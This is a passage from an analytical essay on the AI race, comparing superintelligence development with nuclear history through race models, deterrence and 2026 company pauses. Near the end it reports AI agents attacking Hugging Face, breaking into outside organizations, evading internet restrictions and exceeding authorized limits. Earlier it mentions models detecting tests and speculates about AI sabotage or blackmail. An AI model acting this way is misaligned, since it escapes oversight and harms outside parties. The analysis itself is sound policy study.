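But the two mistakes have different consequences, because belief in a race can create a race. A government that expects its rival to race has reason to hurry, and its hurry gives the rival evidence for the same belief. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about this in 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the point and added that a race makes precautions and dialogue less likely, even if it exists only as a narrative. Edemilson Paraná also describes a self-reinforcing cycle in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article for a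 Chinese state magazine. American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, which in turn persuades Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. The magazine has an interest in criticising those restrictions, but the mechanism does not depend on who is to blame.

Transformer gives a small example of how this might work. When the Trump administration published its Action Plan in July 2025, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

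### Comparing the technologies

Even if both governments are racing, superintelligence may be so unlike the bomb that nuclear history is a poor guide. The table lists the two nuclear races separately.

| | First bomb, 1942–45 | Stockpile race, from 1949 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who builds it** | One government project, with contractors | Governments, with contractors | Private companies, under varying state influence |
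| **Finish line** | A working bomb | None | Disputed |
| **Visibility of progress** | Almost none before the first explosion | Tests detectable; missile numbers uncertain until satellites | Public models visible; internal work mostly hidden |
| **Scarce inputs** | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Bomb fuel, missiles and money | Advanced chips, electricity and researchers |
| **Commercial use** | None | None for the weapons | Very large |
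| **Where the danger lies** | Almost entirely in use | In use, including by accident or false alarm | In building as well as in use |

Companies such as DuPont ran some of the plants that made bomb fuel, but they could not sell it to other customers. AI companies own their models, choose what to release and lobby over the rules. This difference weakens the comparison and makes an agreement between two presidents less likely to be enough, since they would also have to control the companies. The number of developers adds to the difficulty. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. However, most of those projects have far fewer resources than the leading companies, and governments can regulate companies in ways they cannot regulate foreign armies.

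How much being first matters depends on whether the race has a finish line. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* expects AI to improve continuously and says that a declaration of AGI would probably be more of a marketing milestone than a technological one. On this view, the urgency of the Manhattan Project makes little sense for AI, and a country that slowed down for a few months would lose only a few months of benefits. An intelligence explosion would change that, so the comparison with 1942 depends on whether one will happen, which no one can yet confirm, and on whether the resulting advantage would last.

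The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test within days because aircraft collected radioactive particles drifting from Kazakhstan. The US Army's Modern War Institute, in a comparison of nuclear weapons and superintelligence, recalls that some senior officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further evidence. It expects no equivalent of that air sampling for AI, and thinks people may recognise a superintelligence only gradually after someone has built it. This counts against strategies that need a clear moment to act. It also makes imagined races more likely, since an observer who cannot see a rival's progress has to guess. AI is less hidden than the Manhattan Project was in one respect, because anyone can test the models that companies sell, but outsiders remain uncertain about the models they keep internal.

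The comparison works best for scarce inputs. Making enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb took enormous plants, and training a leading model takes a vast number of chips that only a few factories can make. In both cases, a government can slow a rival by restricting something physical. But after Soviet spies stole a bomb design, their country still had to produce the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough hardware to run it. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, while a bomb always needs a minimum amount of fuel.

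Unlike atomic bombs, AI has commercial uses, such as writing software and answering customers' questions, so a pause would cost companies revenue and deprive the public of useful products. These uses also make a rival's behaviour harder to interpret. A uranium enrichment plant on the scale of the one at Oak Ridge had one plausible purpose in 1944, but a new data centre might be for online shopping, military work or a superintelligence project. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning body compares AI with steam engines, electricity and the internet. Such technologies often take decades to spread through an economy, as the Modern War Institute notes, and a country's ability to adopt them can matter more than inventing them first. If AI follows that pattern, China can invest heavily without trying to win any single race.

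### A hazard that physics could settle beforehand

People who built nuclear weapons mostly worried about what would happen if someone used them. The exception came in July 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to study how a bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from that fusion might then cause more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of that part of the work.

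Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the physicists kept checking. Burning air could ignite the air around it only if fusion added energy faster than the hot gas lost it, and very hot gas loses energy quickly because its electrons radiate it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller described the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a 1946 Los Alamos report. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate near the highest that seemed physically possible. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so any reaction would die out. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

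Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. Bethe maintained that the calculation had shown this was impossible. AI developers cannot come close to meeting either standard today. In the surveys used in Roussel and colleagues' model, more than a third of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or higher.

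The physicists could reach an answer because they knew how a disaster would have to unfold and could assume the worst wherever they were uncertain. AI researchers cannot calculate from a planned training run what goals the resulting system will have. They can test a model once it exists, but Rendall and colleagues point out that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour. The Modern War Institute finds no nuclear equivalent to the problem of alignment.

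But nuclear physics did not remove every risk of building and testing nuclear weapons. In March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers made this serious error even though the physics was well understood, which is a reason to be even more careful where no comparable theory exists.

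This last difference most weakens the case for a crash programme. Keep the Future Human objects that people who want to race to AGI assume that whichever state builds it will be able to control it. The United States could reasonably want the atomic bomb before Germany had it, because the bomb would do nothing until someone decided to drop it, but that reasoning fails for a system that nobody can control.

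AI developers have one advantage over Oppenheimer's group, who could not test on a small scale whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A company can build a slightly more capable model, study its failures and then decide whether to continue. This works only if dangerous behaviour appears while people can still correct it and competition leaves them time to look for it.

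## Would the first to build it gain lasting dominance?

The case for winning the race, the case for deterrence, and one of the main arguments for restraint all assume that the first to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Many critics of the nuclear comparison doubt this. To gain lasting dominance, a developer with only a slight lead would have to turn it into vastly better technology, use that technology to gain power over countries that already have nuclear weapons, and keep its rivals from catching up.

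### How a small lead could grow

The argument for lasting dominance depends on an intelligence explosion. During one, a developer four months ahead always has better AI systems doing its research than its rival does, so it makes more progress each month. Its lead may stay at four months while the gap in capability keeps growing.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose two developers follow the same path, one four months behind the other, and measure progress by what the leader now achieves in a month. If both keep a steady pace, the gap stays at four months' worth of progress. Now suppose the leader's pace starts to double every three months, and the rival's does the same four months later.

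| Months since the speed-up began | Gap at a steady pace | Gap if the pace doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 42 |
| 18 | 4 | 167 |

From the fourth month onwards, the growing gap is about 2.6 × 2^(*t*/3) months of progress at the old pace, where *t* is the number of months since the speed-up began. After 18 months, the leader is about 14 years ahead by this measure.

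But the rival is never more than four months behind. If the leader stopped improving, because it ran out of chips or reached some natural limit, the rival would catch up four months later. Speed alone therefore produces a large advantage but not a lasting one. To make it last, the leader would have to use those months to stop its rival, perhaps by sabotaging its project or forcing its government to give up.

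Nobody knows whether progress would accelerate like this. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the experts in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, who think a century's progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow AI down. At ten times the usual pace, a four-month lead would equal a little over three years of ordinary progress, and a twenty-year advantage would require a two-year lead. Three years could be a serious military advantage, but it is far less than the decades of superiority Aschenbrenner saw in the 1991 Gulf War.

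A country ahead in research also has to turn that advantage into weapons, as James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. If an AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight brilliantly, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small design questions and teach an army to use the swarms. Organisations disagree about such choices and keep information from one another, and Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can overcome these problems. A country with a four-month lead might spend most of it waiting for production to start. Automated factories could shorten the wait, but only for a country that had already built them.

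### Four years alone with the bomb

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted about twelve times as long as the four-month lead in the illustration. According to declassified figures, the United States had only 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. When the Atomic Energy Commission briefed President Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

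American leaders hoped the bomb would help them shape the peace. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union more flexible about Eastern Europe. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing important, and the conference ended without agreement. Moscow then blocked the Baruch Plan for international control, and by early 1948 communists ruled Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

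In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb did not stop Stalin from building his own, but it may explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes. It may also have discouraged him from invading Western Europe, though nobody has shown that he planned to.

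Some Americans considered preventing that by force. In early 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Truman never adopted the idea, and he had practical reasons not to. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by mid-1947, while the Soviet army was still in central Europe and could have advanced west in response.

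In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the bombing alone to force a surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing quickly into Western Europe. Truman also had moral objections, telling advisers in 1948 that the bomb was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people, not for military purposes.

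The United States gained few concessions from its nuclear monopoly. Soviet leaders could see that Truman was unlikely to use the bomb except in a major war, and for most of that time he did not have enough bombs to be sure of winning one.

### What superintelligence would change

A superintelligence might escape some of these limits. Its owner could copy the finished system onto every suitable chip it had, rather than slowly building up a stockpile. Rendall and colleagues note that such copying could make AIs far more numerous than people. A superintelligence might also extend its owner's monopoly by breaking into rival laboratories' computers and quietly ruining their work, whereas the bomb did nothing to slow the Soviet programme.

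Superintelligence would also give its owner choices other than mass killing. A president who would never bomb a city without provocation might agree to disable a rival's weapons, steal its plans or turn its population against its government. Truman had no comparable options. Because these methods would be less bloody and easier to deny, a government might be much more willing to use them.

In other respects the leader would be worse off than Truman was. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1947, but China and Russia do now. After Hiroshima, nobody needed proof of what the bomb could do. A government that claimed to have superintelligence might have to demonstrate what the system could do before a rival gave way, and the demonstration would help the rival work out what it had to protect, most importantly its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

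### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would stop the winner of an AI race from dominating its main rivals. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought the bomb was revolutionary because it let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally, but nuclear weapons now make North Korea very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AI still could not safely conquer China or Russia.

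Fearon compares war before the bomb to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the outcome. He thinks a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Kim Jong Un, for instance, probably cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

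To get out of this auction, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A surprise attack would need to find and hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation nobody could test beforehand. The defender could make this harder by using decoys or by keeping its submarines where enemy hunters could not follow. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

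A cyberattack might instead cut the links between a country's leaders and its weapons. Fearon proposes air-gapping those systems more thoroughly (disconnecting them from outside networks) and supplementing encryption with printed tables of random codes. He also expects the damage to be temporary in most cases, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

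States also have many ways around missile defences. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors that track them. If no missile could get through, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack Russian airfields. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

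Some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could explode by accident, and nobody could call back a missile designed to need no further contact after launch. Fearon acknowledges that states might take risky steps to restore their ability to retaliate. So even if nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, it could become more likely to fail.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge what a much greater intelligence could do. They write that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A gorilla that prepared for stronger arms and sharper teeth would not have thought of a rifle. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that is assumed to be beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being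 improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. But he identifies limits on superintelligence that don't depend on human imagination. If a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can know the result in advance, because it lacks the necessary information. He adds that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

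The comparison with gorillas shows that nobody can rule out a way around nuclear deterrence, but it is not evidence that one exists. Fearon's case is strongest if superintelligence arrives slowly enough for other countries to disperse their submarines and secure their networks. A country that recognised the danger too late would have to rely on the forces it already had.

Even if Fearon is right about China and Russia, most countries have no nuclear weapons. The winner might dominate many of them, or take disputed territory that a nuclear power would not risk destruction to defend. Fearon accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, but he guesses that such technology would generally help defenders more, because attackers expose themselves when they cross ground. Nuclear weapons also offer little protection against propaganda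 or economic dependence. A country could therefore gain a lot from being first, even if it could not dictate to its strongest rivals.

Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming attack could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, even if the attack would have failed. Fearon's argument can reduce this danger only if leaders believe it.

### How long leads last now

Today's AI leaders hold their lead for far less time than the United States held its monopoly on the bomb. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes at the top by June 2026. Later leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

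These figures make leads look shorter than they are, because Epoch AI tracks the leading model rather than the leading developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 and its o1 led for the next 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

The American lead over China has lasted longer than any company's lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

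In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. They counted an open model as having caught up once an older closed model was no longer significantly better. The lag would have been six months if they had required the open model to score higher. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

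*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

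A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that the 4-to-7-month figure does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The gap had not necessarily widened, since Epoch AI and AISI measure it differently.

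If an intelligence explosion began under these conditions, several developers would probably be within months of one another. The measured lags do not show what would happen next, because they come from a period when people still directed AI research, and because they measure how long a rival takes to catch up rather than how far behind its capabilities are in the meantime. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, after twelve months of acceleration, a seven-week lead would equal nearly two years of progress at today's pace. A seven-month lead, about the average gap between the United States and China, would equal more than four and a half years.

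Public tests might also miss the intelligence explosion. If a developer kept its self-improving systems for its own use, its position on public leaderboards would hardly change.

It is hard to infer military power from benchmark scores. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Nobody knows what score would show that a model could find every hidden submarine.

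## Can careful developers keep pace as rivals multiply?

A developer that delays its work for safety stays ahead only if the delay is shorter than its lead. A six-month lead will cover four months of extra testing but not eight. Whether a careful developer can win therefore depends on how close its nearest rival is, and a developer with many rivals will probably have one close behind.

### How extra rivals shorten a lead

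Suppose each rival is between 0 and 12 months behind the leader, with every position in that range equally likely. A single rival will be 6 months behind on average. If there are two, the leader's margin depends only on the closer one, which will be 4 months behind on average. In general, *k* rivals divide the 12 months into *k* + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the leader will be 12/(*k* + 1) months ahead of the closest rival on average.

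| Rivals | Expected lead (months) | Chance of still leading after a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 2 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 6% |

The extra rivals in this example are no better than the first. The lead shrinks only because a larger group is more likely to include one close behind the leader.

In practice, most developers are too far behind to affect the race, but the leading ones stay close together, partly because they copy each other's methods. Recent models have held the top place on Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks, so a company that delayed by three months would usually lose the lead.

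The illustration also assumes that rivals keep the same speed whatever the leader does. But if the leader slowed down, they might slow down too, or they might speed up to try to overtake. Judging which is more likely requires a model in which developers choose how careful to be.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offered an early model of the choice between speed and safety that researchers still build on. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

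The parameter *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with haste. When *µ* is 1, the largest possible difference in capability between teams affects the race as much as the difference between taking every precaution and taking none. When *µ* is much higher, a weak team gains little by cutting corners because it will probably lose anyway.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

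In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real life, because developers know what staff and computers they have but not how hard the remaining problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

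- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. It therefore gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. It therefore loses *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the probability is zero.

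More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often, so it has less to lose from taking risks, but it gains just as much from a small increase in speed. The table shows the result when *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
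| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams, because the formula depends only on the two multiplied together. A government may find it easier to improve relations between competitors than to reduce their number. Armstrong and colleagues recommend doing both, by building trust and encouraging teams to merge. However, extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'.

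The model is much simpler than a real race, so its percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could vary between pairs of teams, that teams might roughly know one another's capabilities, and that a real race would unfold over time. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot become more careful after a frightening incident. Only the winning team can cause a disaster. The model also leaves out regulators and customers who might prefer a safer product. Later models fill some of these gaps.

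### What later models add

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which teams copy whichever approach is doing well. Careless teams work faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. When the prize is close and large, the outcome depends on *p*, the chance of a setback, and *v*, how many times faster careless teams are.

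Two careless teams finish *v* times as quickly as two careful ones, but lose their winnings with probability *p*. Both would do better by being careful if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But carefulness spreads by imitation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), because a careless team takes the whole prize when it meets a careful one. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When *p* is between the two thresholds, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off if all teams were careful.

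Adding teams raises the upper threshold, since a larger group is more likely to include one that cuts corners and wins. With enough teams, no level of risk is high enough to make them careful without outside pressure. Han and colleagues therefore see a stronger case for regulation when there are many competitors, but they warn that it can do harm when the risk is low. If the prize is far off, everyday earnings matter more than winning, and developers may be more careful than is good for society.

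*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

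This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also complicates the case for limiting compute. If only a few firms are competing, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they put some of the extra into safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the ones that remain. That would also concentrate power in fewer hands, which is a serious drawback if one of those firms might misuse it.

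*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies would go in a race than under a common limit. The paper covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of every company.

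| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company in a three-way race counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and it expects to lose customers if it slows down. So it will delay by a month only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together.

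The figures for three racing companies are assumptions rather than results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the reward for speed until three companies chose to spend half their compute on research. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common limit reduces it to about 4 per cent. If the danger is below about 12 per cent, no reward for speed can reproduce the assumed race. In the model, revenue earned during takeoff also has no value, so four companies spend 95 per cent of their compute on research and 5 per cent on safety, leaving none for customers. This is unrealistic because real companies need customers to pay for their chips.

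All these models link more competitors to more danger, at least in most conditions, but they assume that winning is very valuable and that caution slows development. They are less clear about the effect of one company slowing down alone. UChicago News reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's example, if one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as a limit on all three would bring.

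Gan also finds that smaller steps can backfire. When one of *N* companies slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company would have without it. Otherwise they speed up. With two companies, the rival always follows. The prize must be worth more than 3 times as much with three companies, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. In this model, a careful developer may be able to get a single competitor to slow down, but it is much less likely to succeed with several.

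### An experiment with 172 pairs

People might not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested this with 172 pairs of people recruited online. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more straight away. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine.

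The company that had gone further won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the version with a 10 per cent maximum risk later.

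The rules may help to explain the first result. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the riskiest version it carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Someone who wanted to get slightly ahead therefore had little reason to care whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent.

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to follow their opponent. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

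The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. But this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on the player's choice in the previous round. The paper acknowledges that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause and effect. The result fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard may race while the frontrunner pauses, but confirming it would require a new experiment.

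Competitors in this experiment could harm only themselves by taking risks, whereas a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would harm everyone. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or they might see less point in restraint if a rival could cause the same harm anyway. The experiment also never had more than two competitors, so it cannot show what happens when rivals multiply. Most usefully, it suggests that one developer's carelessness can spread to another that would have preferred to be careful.

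### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic has been open about this kind of pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional promise. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

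Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to meet the higher standard only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

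Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had moved slowly on safety, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without help from national security agencies.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. This loss of trust matters because a conditional promise works only if others believe it, and by changing its pledge Anthropic has given them a reason not to. But the old promise may never have been credible, since competitors could expect a company to abandon it once it became too hard to keep. Voluntary limits on speed may not be credible either, because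 in Gan's model each company gains by breaking them.

Companies did pause some work later in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After discovering that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

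OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until it was confident in additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

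Competitors kept introducing new models. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, and DeepSeek released a test version of a new model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1. Meta was a partial exception. Mark Zuckerberg said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

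The effect of the pauses on the race is hard to judge. In early September, Astra shared first place with an Anthropic model on an index of AI ability published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was ahead by five points. OpenAI's pauses cannot fully explain this lead, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped training in September. Anthropic also took the lead despite pausing some of its own work in August.

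These pauses suggest that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain competitive, but they do not show that it could stop for the year or two that Amodei thinks might be useful. The companies were also fixing unreliable products after failures, which is different from giving up a lead as a precaution.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

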